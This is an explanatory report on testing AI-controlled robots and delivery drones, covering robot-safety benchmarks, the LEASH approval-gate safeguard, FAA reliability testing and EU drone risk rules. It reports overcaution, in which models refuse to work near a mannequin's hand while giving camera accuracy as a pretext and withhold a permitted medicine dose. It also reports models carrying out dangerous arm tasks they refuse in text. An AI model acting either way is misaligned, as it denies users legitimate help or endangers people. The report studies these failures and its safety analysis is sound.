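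A low harm rate can also mean that the robot does very little. One commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm in an adapted set of 13 tasks, but its safe success rate was 28%. Three of those tasks were refusal tasks, so a robot that did nothing would have scored 23%.

### Refusing to work near a person

One physical task required the robot to move a cleaver around a hand, and another required it to put a small knife down beside a hand. In similar simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra moved a sharp or heavy object around an arm safely in 16 of 18 runs, and handed over a sharp tool safely in 14 of 18. On the physical robot arm, the four models with the lowest harm rates there, including GPT-6 Astra, all declined both tasks without moving.

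When asked why, the models gave the cameras' accuracy and calibration as the reason. But when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started work at once with the same cameras. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious around people. They call this the "Human-Presence Gap", although the scenes contained a mannequin and no real people.

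A robot can reasonably refuse to wave a cleaver around someone's hand, but the same reaction would be a problem in a hospital corridor, where people are usually nearby and a sudden halt can cause a collision. According to Hansen and Xu, after ER 2 stops a humanoid for someone nearby, it resumes only once the area is clear. That suits a workshop, but in a busy corridor the area might never be clear. Designers also can't rely on the stop to protect people, since Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

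Overcaution can also cause harm that RoboRisk doesn't count. In 15 simulated runs, users asked for a permitted dose of medicine in a drink and later for a second dose that would exceed their limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused to give even the first dose every time. RoboRisk scores a withheld dose as safe but incomplete, even though missing a blood pressure pill could harm a patient who needs it.

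### What a tabletop arm can show about other machines

RoboRisk's results probably apply best to robots that handle objects indoors. A hospital robot with an arm would face many of the same hazards, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model that carries milk over a power strip on a table to be more careful on a ward. The test measures whether a model recognizes common hazards and plans around them.

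Results from a tabletop arm are much weaker evidence about robots moving through a street. The arm has a fixed base, a small workspace and cameras close to the objects, and it can usually stop and wait without endangering anyone. A sidewalk robot has to recognize hazards from farther away, in rain or at night, while it and the people around it are moving.

The simulated streets in Xu and colleagues' experiment cover some of what is missing, with oil, water and tripping hazards as well as pedestrians and traffic lights. Across the eight models tested, response time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93% of the variation in collisions. Extra thinking can make a robot safer at a table with little downside, but on a street it can leave the robot standing in the way. A patch of oil is a fairly simple hazard, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot would recognize a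 fire exit or a guide dog.

None of these tests involves a drone. A drone releasing a parcel is the closest equivalent to an arm opening its gripper, so the idea of checking the scene before letting go still applies. The test numbers can't be used for drones, because an arm can hold a cup indefinitely while it replans, but a hovering drone uses up its battery.

### How LEASH checks tasks, actions and irreversible steps

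LEASH is the safeguard that Zhu and colleagues built to reduce these harms. The name stands for "Lease-Enforced Agentic Safety Harness", and a lease here is permission to do one thing. The planner has no standing permission to move the robot. It has to get approval from three gates:

1. The *task gate* checks the instruction against the current camera images and can end the task.
2. The *action gate* checks each movement or skill before it starts.
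3. The *commit gate* pauses a longer skill just before a step that may be irreversible. So far this covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

Suppose a user asks the arm to put a cup of water on a coaster beyond a laptop. The task gate approves the request because it is reasonable. The planner proposes a direct route over the laptop, and the action gate rejects it. The planner then rechecks the scene and proposes a detour. Once the cup is above the coaster, the commit gate checks the scene before the gripper opens, because a hand or a cat may have entered the scene since the movement began.

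Each gate sends the instruction, images and recent actions to a *decision model*, a fast AI model that returns a score instead of writing text. The score *s* runs from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, and the gate compares it with a threshold τ:

allow if *s* > τ, otherwise reject

The threshold is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate, so an action that scores 0.4 would fail at the action gate but pass at the commit gate. This is surprising, because steps that can't be undone would seem to need the strictest check. The commit threshold may be lower because repeated rejections at that point would leave the arm holding the object with nowhere to put it. The scores aren't measured probabilities of harm, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the gate accepts a 50% risk.

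With LEASH, harmful simulated runs fell from 31 to 0 for GPT-6 Astra, from 51 to 4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 25 to 16 for Gemini 4 Argon, and from 169 to 35 for GPT-6 Luna. On the physical arm, four of the five models caused no harm, and Grok 4.7's harmful runs fell from 10 to 5. All six models also completed more tasks safely.

Zero harms in 13 runs is weak evidence, because the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. For GPT-6 Astra, which had zero in 276 runs, the equivalent figure is about 1%. Even the 1% figure assumes that the runs are independent, but the 92 simulated tasks are variations on 19 basic ones. On the physical arm, the four successful models each completed 11 of the 13 tasks. LEASH prevented harm in the other two, which both had a knife near a hand, but the robots didn't complete them.

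It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates. LEASH gives the planner and all three gates a written policy of 13 safety rules, which the unprotected models didn't receive. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy without the gates because a full set of comparisons would have needed thousands more runs. The default task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation, and the stronger planners refused the rest. Giving the planner the rules may therefore account for much of the benefit.

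Several of those rules closely match the test. One forbids carrying open liquids over objects that moisture could damage, and others cover allergies, medicine limits and recently heated objects. LEASH might do noticeably worse with a hazard that isn't on the list, such as a parcel blocking a wheelchair ramp.

The average run took 249.3 seconds with LEASH and 245.2 without, an increase of 1.7%. The checks added about half a cent to a cost of 79 cents. But this overhead is small mainly because the planner is slow. Each check takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is fast enough for an action that can wait, such as releasing a parcel, but too slow to replace an on-board system that stops for people.

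### Which checks would work offline

LEASH as tested wouldn't work without a connection, because all three gates call hosted models. Parts of it could still help a machine that has lost its connection.

The task gate is the easiest to keep, because a delivery robot's task can be checked before the robot leaves. The check would cover the parcel, the destination and the customer's request, but not the scene at the door. The written policy can be stored on the machine too, but it only helps if the planner that reads it also runs on board.

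The commit gate uses ordinary code to detect that the gripper is about to open or that the robot is about to pour, so detection can run on board. Judging whether the step is safe takes a model. If the robot can't reach one, its code can refuse permission and keep the gripper closed. The action gate has no such simple fallback, because it has to judge every movement in context.

Refusing by default makes sense only when waiting is safe, as it is for a robot holding a hot drink but not for a drone that has to land. Designers therefore need to set the default for each action separately.

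Running a smaller reviewer on the machine would solve much of this if it were good enough. The best evidence on whether it is good enough is a year old. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller, faster models generally did worse on questions about physical danger. GPT-5's two smaller versions were 5% and 20% less accurate than the full model at identifying the likely injury, and 17% and 19% less accurate at judging whether it would be severe. Extra thinking time narrowed the gap on a related test, but a moving robot may not have that time.

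### Tests of answers and tests of actions

Jindal and colleagues' test, ASIMOV-2.0, is part of a Google DeepMind series. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built the first version from real scenes and hospital injury reports (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). That version contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. ASIMOV-2.0 is smaller but has more carefully checked answers, with five people labeling each written scenario and video.

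The 319 written scenarios are based on American emergency-room reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help. The three leading models of the time identified the injury correctly in 92% of scenarios on average. The top score for judging an action's effect was only 74%.

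The models did worse on video than on text. On 287 short AI-generated videos, GPT-5's accuracy at recognizing the risk was 40% below its score on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% below. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An early estimate does little harm, but acting on a late one would not prevent the injury.

In a third part, the model must point to objects in 164 images while respecting the robot's limits, such as a maximum weight. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. Pointing is closer to acting than answering a multiple-choice question is, but no robot moves during the test. In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe requests to an action model and asks for human help when it is unsure. The announcement includes no scores.

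A model's answers in text are a poor guide to what it does when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models the same five dangerous tasks in text and as controllers of a two-armed robot. Most of the instructions in their test, RoboHarm, sound ordinary, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, they refused 18% of 612 trials when directing the grippers and 41% of 252 when directing the joints.

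Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because some of the controllers received the same list of objects as the models answering in text and still refused no more often. In 174 physical runs in which a model agreed to heat the can, its output never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. The models seem to check for danger once, at the start, which is a good reason to add a separate check before irreversible steps.

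| Test | What the model does | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Answers questions and points | 770 texts, videos and images | Named the likely injury in 92% of texts; pointed to forbidden objects in 39–75% of images |
| RoboHarm | Answers in text, then controls arms | 5 tasks, 864 physical trials | Refused 73% in text, 18–25% in simulated control |
| ArmedAgent | Controls an arm | 36 tasks | 71–100% of well-meant requests ended unsafely |
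| RoboRisk | Controls an arm | 105 tasks | Harm in 9–77% of runs |

The table's figure for ArmedAgent, Sun and Zhang's test, covers only users who mean no harm. In one task, the user asks the robot to wipe an object, but the object is a power strip and the cloth is wet. No model refused or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 71% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high, possibly because it became better at completing tasks.

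These results are hard to reconcile with RoboRisk, in which GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in 88% of the simulated refusal tasks. In RoboHarm, six models including Astra refused only 8 of 254 physical trials involving the can or a power bank meant to go into a pot of water. The tests differ in their scenes, wording and control software, and RoboHarm counts refusals while the other two count unsafe outcomes. A harm rate therefore depends on the whole setup, not just the model, and an operator who changes the camera, the instructions or the software should measure it again.

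Tests that carry out a robot's movements also have gaps. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores the movements of robot models in existing simulated tasks, recording how often a robot completes a task unsafely and how serious the violations are. Its scenes contain no people, and it doesn't cover burns or actual spills, so a good score would be little evidence that a robot can safely hand someone a cup of tea.

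### Training safety in or checking it from outside

Researchers disagree about whether to make the robot's main model safer through training or to put a separate check around it. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples, first showing it how to check each object against the rules and then penalizing it for pointing to forbidden ones. It broke fewer rules than every major model they compared it with, and its reasoning became about half as long. Xu and colleagues trained a model for their simulated streets on recorded runs, and it had about a ninth as many collisions per 100 meters of progress as with prompting alone.

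A model trained to act safely doesn't need a server to check its decisions, so it can stay safe when the connection drops. It can also plan a safe route from the start instead of having dangerous ones repeatedly rejected by a gate. But Jindal and colleagues used the same method to make their training examples and their test, which may make the result look better than it is. RoboHarm also shows that safe behavior learned in one setting can disappear in another. And an operator who rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it or loosen a built-in rule that makes it freeze near people.

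An outside check avoids some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues can put LEASH around a new model on the day it is released, and a user can edit LEASH's rules. LEASH also records each rejection, although the gates give a score without a reason.

LEASH's weakness is that its checker is another learned model, unlike the simple, checked monitor in run-time assurance. The checker uses images from the same cameras as the planner, so both can miss the same hazard. In Sun and colleagues' physical trials, the model failed most often by misidentifying an object, and no threshold helps if the checker makes the same mistake. LEASH's task gate was right 81% of the time in simulation with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 67% to 73% on the physical arm, probably because the camera images were poorer.

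Google DeepMind uses both methods. According to The Robot Report, DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 models reason about safety before they act and trigger on-board systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. Combining the methods is probably right for machines near the public, but the planner has to be reasonably safe before anyone adds the checks. With GPT-6 Luna in control, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate in simulation, depending on the decision model. Zhu and colleagues advise against using either Luna or Grok 4.7 on a physical robot.

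## Testing the machine before it works near people

How often a robot or drone harms people depends on the whole setup, so developers have to test the complete machine. Testing usually starts in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and ends on public streets.

### From simulation to the street

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions across thousands of versions of a scene | Anything the programmers left out, such as very clean glass | The machine hits a simulated person it had time to avoid |
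| Real on-board computers, simulated inputs | Software that crashes or responds too slowly | Dirty lenses, worn brakes | A missed deadline for braking or balance |
| Fault injection | Whether the backups work | Faults nobody thought of | One likely fault makes the machine lose control or leave its area |
| Closed-site trials | Real braking distances, wind and sensor errors | People who don't know about the test | Any dangerous failure the team can't explain |
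| Supervised operation | Odd streets and unexpected behavior by the public | Rare failures | A supervisor has to step in to prevent an injury |
| Wider release | Rare failures, and faults the whole fleet shares | Conditions the fleet hasn't met yet | A serious injury, or more failures than the risk limit allows |

Simulation can cover far more situations than any other stage of testing, but still only a tiny fraction of what could happen. The National Academies give the example of TCAS, the system that warns airliners about each other. It has an estimated 10⁴⁰ possible states, and engineers were still finding problems in it after many years of service. Self-driving cars still had accidents on real roads after their developers had run billions of simulated cases.

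Simulated safety results can also differ from real ones. Zhu and colleagues tested AI-controlled arms in RoboRisk, where GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon together caused harm in 13% of simulated runs and 23% of physical ones. Chance could explain much of that gap, since there were only 39 physical runs, and the mix of tasks also differed. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's refusal to work near a mannequin's hand. It had mostly managed similar tasks safely in simulation, so a developer relying on those results would not have expected it to refuse.

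Running the software on the machine's own computers reveals delays that don't show up in a simulator that pauses while the software computes. The sidewalk robot in the earlier example had 0.39 seconds to react to a person 4 meters away. If its computer usually takes 0.3 seconds but needs 0.5 when it overheats, the robot's software could pass its tests on a cool workstation, yet the robot could still hit someone in hot weather.

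In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the machine responds. They can switch off a motor, but they should also make a sensor freeze, lag or report a plausible wrong value. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs, and testing each pair in ten phases of a delivery would take 1,900 trials. Engineers therefore run most combinations in simulation and save physical trials for pairs likely to share a cause, such as interference that blocks both GPS and the command link.

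When a person steps in during supervised operation, no one learns what the machine would have done. Developers can partly recover this information by replaying each situation in simulation without the intervention.

### Cutting the network at the worst moment

A machine that has to protect people without a connection needs a test in which it loses the connection at the worst possible time. Engineers may not be able to guess when that is. For a drone, it could be when the parcel is halfway to the ground on its line, or when the battery has barely enough charge to fly home into the wind.

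Testers can search for the most dangerous moment for a drone to lose its link to the pilot by simulating a ten-minute delivery and cutting the link at every tenth of a second, which takes 6,000 runs. They then repeat the most dangerous cases with a real drone on a closed site, without warning the pilot. The tests should include a link that fails in only one direction, a link that slows down without failing, and a link that returns halfway through the drone's response. The drone passes if it reaches a safe state inside the test area and ignores any command that has expired.

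For the scripted link failures in NASA's 2019 city trials, the organizers told the crews to act as if the links had failed, according to Jung and Nag. That is a good rehearsal for the crews and the traffic software, but it doesn't show how a drone behaves when it actually loses its radio link.

### How much failure-free running proves

Suppose a machine has run for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If it fails at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of such a clean record is

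*e*^(−*rn*)

When *r* is 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record equals *e*⁻³, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

To support a claim of no more than one failure in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million failure-free hours. If each drone flies 8 hours a day, as the table assumes, a fleet of 1,000 would need about 375 days. A test program has far fewer drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) requires at least three aircraft.

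| Claim to support | Failure-free hours | Time with 3 drones | Time with 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | Under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 4 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 375 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | About 1,000 years |

A small test program can therefore rule out only a very unreliable machine. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be one failure in 1,000 hours, which would mean eight failures a day in a fleet of 1,000 machines that each run eight hours a day. But a company can't reach 3 million hours without a large fleet, so much of the evidence comes from machines already operating around the public.

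A good machine can also fail the test. A drone that averages exactly one failure per million hours has a 5% chance of flying 3 million hours without one, and a drone ten times as reliable still has only a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

### Why an update or a new city weakens the count

Those hours apply to one version of the machine in one range of conditions. The two Amazon drones that cut their own power at Pendleton had recently received a software update, and more hours on the previous version could not have revealed the fault. If a fleet of 1,000 drones got new software every 30 days, it would log only 240,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, those hours would only support a claim that the drones fail less than once in 80,000 hours.

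If an update affects only the route planner, the earlier test hours are still good evidence about the motors, so starting again from zero would be too strict. But the developer has to show that the change can't affect anything else. Running the new software on recorded flights before releasing it also helps. Amazon (2025) accepts that each change in a product's design or use requires a similar change in how the company proves it safe.

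Moving to a new city changes the flying conditions even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has flown 3 million hours without a failure, but only 30,000 of those hours (1%) were in strong gusts. That record would be consistent with one failure in every 10,000 hours of gusty flying. If the new city is gusty 20% of the time, drones there could fail once in 50,000 hours, which is 20 times the rate of one in a million hours estimated from the overall record.

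### The FAA's durability and reliability tests

Since no company can fly millions of hours before approval, the FAA created a shorter program called durability and reliability (D&R) testing. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* says this testing provides "basic assurance that the aircraft will operate as intended." A company that passes can get a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA judges the whole system mainly by how it flies, instead of examining every part against a detailed design standard.

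The process is for "low-risk" drones. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study for the FAA by three colleges, lists the conditions. The drone must stay below 400 feet, keep away from open-air crowds and known icing, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. An MK30 in cruise has about half that, so "low-risk" only makes sense compared with crewed aircraft.

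Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out what Wing has to show for its 15-pound Hummingbird. The test flights must cover the whole range of distances, weights, winds and temperatures in which Wing intends to fly, including the worst combinations. Several rules prevent a company from flattering its own results:

- Every flight counts once an aircraft has started the tests.
- The pilots can't need exceptional skill, and they have to manage as many drones at once as they would in service.
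- The ground equipment can't be better than the minimum that the company specifies.
- The drones get no maintenance beyond the normal schedule.

ASTM adds that the hardware and software must stay the same throughout.

To pass, the drones must complete the program without crashing, losing control, leaving their permitted area or making an emergency landing outside a site agreed in advance. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected to the last condition because landing in an empty field may be the safest response when a drone detects a fault. The FAA replied that these flights measure how often the drone fails, and that separate tests measure what happens when it does. The distinction makes sense statistically, but counting such landings as failures could tempt a designer to make the software less likely to land early.

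In those separate tests, engineers cause likely failures of the motors, command link, GPS, control station and any flight-control part without a backup. Each test takes place at the most critical phase of flight, with the pilot supervising the maximum number of drones. That maximum is 20 unless the FAA agrees to more, fewer than the 32 that Wing's air-carrier approval allows. If the link fails, the drone must carry out a planned response "automatically and immediately", and the company must show that the pilot can regain control afterward.

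The criteria don't specify how many hours Wing must fly. The FAA settles that separately with each company, based on the level of reliability the company proposes to demonstrate. The FAA originally based the tests on the population density below the drone, presumably because the same crash rate does more harm where more people live. By 2022, when it issued final criteria for Amazon's MK27-2, it instead based the tests on the limits of the environment where the company intended to operate (Federal Register, 2022). ASSURE found that the required hours now depended on a "reliability category", and that the change had disrupted companies' budgets and test plans.

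Without the number of hours flown, outsiders can't work out what a pass proves. The original estimate of 90 days for the whole process gives a rough idea. If three drones flew 8 hours a day for all 90 days, they would log 2,160 hours, enough to support a claim of at most one failure per 720 hours. Each hour is more informative than an ordinary one because the FAA chose difficult conditions, but it isn't a thousand times more informative.

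The Air Line Pilots Association asked for a numerical standard, suggesting one failure in a billion flight hours for the systems that keep drones clear of other aircraft. No flight test could have demonstrated that rate. The FAA declined to set one, saying it had allowed for the risk through the drone's size, speed, height and operating limits.

The FAA had said that testing should show that a drone "always" lands well clear of all people. Wing objected that no test could prove this. The FAA replied that it needed demanding tests because Wing's system relies on on-board decisions instead of a pilot, but that the agency would define the boundaries in each test plan.

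If a drone fails during the program, the FAA can reset its hours to zero, depending on how much the drone must be redesigned. The coalition wanted a proportionate penalty for a company that finds and fixes the cause. It is reasonable to keep some of the hours after a narrow fix, but a company that keeps them all after every failure could eventually build a clean record by combining hours from several different designs.

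The 90-day estimate was far too short. ASSURE followed several companies and, after two and a half years, knew of only a few that had reached the flight-test stage. Some had dropped out. Matternet's M2 took four years to become the first non-military drone with an FAA type certificate, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, manufacturers would instead test their drones against industry standards and declare that the drones comply, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

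### The safety case

The National Academies point out that safety engineers have always supplemented testing and simulation by modeling the system and analyzing whether it could reach a dangerous state. A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the assumptions.

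For a sidewalk robot, the main claim might be that a lost connection will strand it in the road no more than once in a million crossings. The numbers here are invented:

- **The robot loses its connection in at most 1 crossing in 10,000.** The evidence is a log of connections on the streets it will use.
- **When that happens, it fails to clear the road at most 1 time in 100.** The evidence is 300 closed-site trials without a failure, since 3/300 is 1%.
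- **The two events are independent.** This is an assumption.

Multiplying 1/10,000 by 1/100 gives one in a million. A fleet making 100,000 crossings a day would strand a robot about once every ten days.

A skeptical reviewer would probably challenge the assumption, because a street festival can both overload the cellular network and block the far ramp with people. If every lost connection happened in such a crowd, and the robot failed to clear the road 1 time in 5, two robots a day would get stuck in the road. The developer would have to repeat the trials with a blocked ramp or keep the robots away from festivals.

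The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the machine approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the plane was safe and treated the document as paperwork.

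Defenders reply that this is a reason to write better safety cases, because an outsider can find a weak assumption much more easily in an explicit argument than in a stack of test reports. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended shortening them and renaming them "risk cases". The defenders' reply is convincing only if the outsider can see the evidence and has the power to reject the case.

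Developers can also make a safety case harder to adjust after the fact by stating in advance what would disprove it. If the robot's risk of stranding were one in a million per crossing, as claimed, the chance of a stranding in the first 10,000 crossings would be only 1%. A single stranding that early should therefore be enough to suspend the service and reopen the case.

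## Getting approval for delivery drones

The national aviation authority is the outside body that can reject a delivery drone's safety case. These authorities traditionally approve the aircraft, the pilot and the company separately, because they expect a licensed pilot to make the decisions in flight. A delivery drone's software makes many of those decisions instead, and countries disagree about what evidence approval should require and who is responsible for a bad decision.

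### The present American route

Part 107, the American rules for small drones, requires that someone on the ground can see the drone with nothing stronger than glasses or contact lenses. A company can ask the FAA to waive this rule, and many do, for example to inspect power lines. But the regulations don't let the FAA grant this waiver to a company that carries other people's goods for pay. A delivery company therefore has to become an air carrier under Part 135, which also covers charter planes.

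The air-carrier rules assume the pilot is on board. Rupprecht Law's *Beyond line of sight drone operations* explains that one general flight rule requires whoever operates an aircraft to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft." A pilot in an office miles away can't do that, so the company needs an exemption and has to show that the drone can avoid other aircraft another way, such as by using receivers that pick up their broadcasts. If the drone's design has no type certificate, the company needs another exemption to fly it. The FAA also has to review the environmental effects before service starts.

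This process lets the FAA fit its conditions to a particular drone and city, but it is slow, and each new applicant repeats much the same argument.

### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed a standard set of rules, Part 108, to give companies a "predictable and clear pathway" to these flights. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet and no faster than 87 knots (100 mph), from sites with controlled access. Companies would still need FAA approval for each area, but would no longer need exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft.

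Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that a company would apply for a permit or a certificate, depending on the scale and risk of its flights. The FAA could issue permits quickly for lower-risk operations. A package-delivery permit would cover up to 100 active aircraft, about as many as four of Wing's nests can hold, so larger fleets would need certificates. For a certificate, the agency would examine the operation thoroughly and require a training program and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and correcting hazards, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

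The choice between a permit and a certificate also depends on how many people are below. Part 108 would sort the ground into five categories by population density, with stricter conditions as density rises. Permits would allow flights over areas up to Category 3, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, and Categories 4 and 5 would require a certificate. Category 5 would cover everywhere within half a mile of a cell on a national population map that contains at least 2,500 people. Each cell is only about 90 meters across, so reaching 2,500 takes something like a large office tower, but a single tower would put about 2 square kilometers around it into the strictest category.

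The proposal also bans flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts, sporting events and crowded parks. Operators can't rely on a density map to comply with this ban, because a field that is empty most days may hold a soccer tournament on Saturday. They need live information about crowds, and the drone must be able to detect crowds that nobody reported.

Part 108 relies on automation much more explicitly than the current rules. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease." A certificated company would have an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch the aircraft and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

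The aircraft would have to be simple to supervise, which in practice rules out flying it by hand. In *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone*, the Chinese drone maker DJI objects that this would exclude most existing drones, including ones that police and inspectors switch between automatic and manual flight. DJI has an interest because it sells those drones, but a police pilot searching for a missing person does need to steer. The objection is weaker for deliveries, because a pilot supervising 32 drones won't steer one around a tree by hand, and manual control over a delayed link could make an emergency worse.

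The FAA's summary treats a lost link mainly as the responsibility of the operator, who must ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact. The proposal leaves much of the technical detail about the aircraft to industry standards, so those standards will largely determine how well the drone responds to a lost link. Operators would also have to report losses of communication and unplanned landings to the FAA. These reports could give the agency a count of how often whole fleets lose contact, which it now largely lacks.

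Other operators also need to know about such failures. Part 108 would rely on approved data companies to keep planned flights apart and detect when a drone departs from its plan. DroneLife describes a provision for alerting others in the airspace to abnormal flights. These alerts could replace the chain of people who relayed this information in NASA's city trials.

The biggest change for manufacturers is that they could declare their own designs compliant. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* argues that a manufacturer would then bear full liability for its declaration. This is a commentator's reading of a draft rule, and courts may disagree. Liability would also help only after an accident, whereas the existing test program involves the FAA before the drone enters service.

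Part 108 isn't law yet. A White House order called for a final rule by early February 2026, but in January the FAA reopened the proposal for comments, which Daleo calls atypical. The rule went to the White House for review on July 10. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline. The rule was still under review the next morning.

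The delay leaves companies planning around a draft rule. According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft, Part 108, would end new Part 107 waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight, with no clear way for existing waiver holders to move to the new rules. Industry groups want the FAA to recognize those operators' safety records. That seems fair where the drone, software and area stay the same, but a good record inspecting rural pipelines is weak evidence that an operator can fly safely over back yards.

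### Who has to give way

The FAA reopened the comments because of a dispute over right of way. Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft, with four exceptions set out in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The drone would have to give way if the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative
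- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- is in the controlled airspace around a busy airport (Class B or C)
- is over a Category 5 area.

In those last two places, the drone would also need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Elsewhere it could rely on broadcasts, so the pilot of an old plane without a transmitter would have to keep clear of a drone over farmland or a suburb.

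More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments mentioned this proposal. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) says many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft." The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants to keep the existing rules, which are based on how well each aircraft can maneuver, and to require drones to detect every aircraft, including those that don't broadcast.

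Drone companies and others reply that equipment for doing this is too expensive and its value is unproven. Many commenters would rather put transmitters in more crewed aircraft, and were very interested in cheap portable ones. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B in all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against it because of the cost to their owners.

The pilots have the better argument about who should yield, because nobody can give way to something they haven't seen. The FAA's long-standing advice is that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognize the danger and move out of the way. If a crop duster flying at 60 meters per second meets a delivery drone head-on at 26, they close at 86 meters per second, so the pilot has to spot the drone from

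86 × 12.5 = 1,075 meters

From about a kilometer away, a drone 1.5 meters across looks about a sixth as wide as the full moon, and a crop duster pilot looking for it also has to watch for wires.

But the drone companies are right that detection equipment adds weight as well as expense, and a heavier drone hits the ground harder. A working transmitter in a crop duster lets every nearby drone detect the plane. The FAA has asked whether portable devices can warn the pilot when they fail, which matters a great deal if the drone has no other way to detect the plane. Requiring both transmitters on planes and detection equipment on drones would be safest. If the FAA requires only transmitters, it should at least not give a drone priority over a plane that the drone can't detect.

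### One delivery route under SORA 2.5

European Union rules divide drone flights into an *open* category for low-risk flying, a *certified* category that resembles ordinary aviation, and a *specific* category between them, which covers most deliveries. In the specific category, the operator gives its national authority a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in 2025.

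Consider an invented drone that measures 1.5 meters across, weighs 11 kg with its parcel and has a top speed of 30 meters per second. It will fly 80 meters above a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometer. SORA starts with a *ground risk class*, which depends on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. This is part of the table:

| People per square kilometer | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
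|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area with no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The drone belongs in the middle column, so the route starts in class 6. The class depends on the most densely populated part of the route, including a safety buffer on each side. Under a simple rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's flight height, here 80 meters. But if the drone comes down by parachute at 5.5 meters per second, it takes 14.5 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 meters per second carries it 116 meters. The buffer has to be at least that wide. If the buffer includes an apartment complex that raises the local density above 5,000, the whole route moves to class 7, so the operator should route around the complex.

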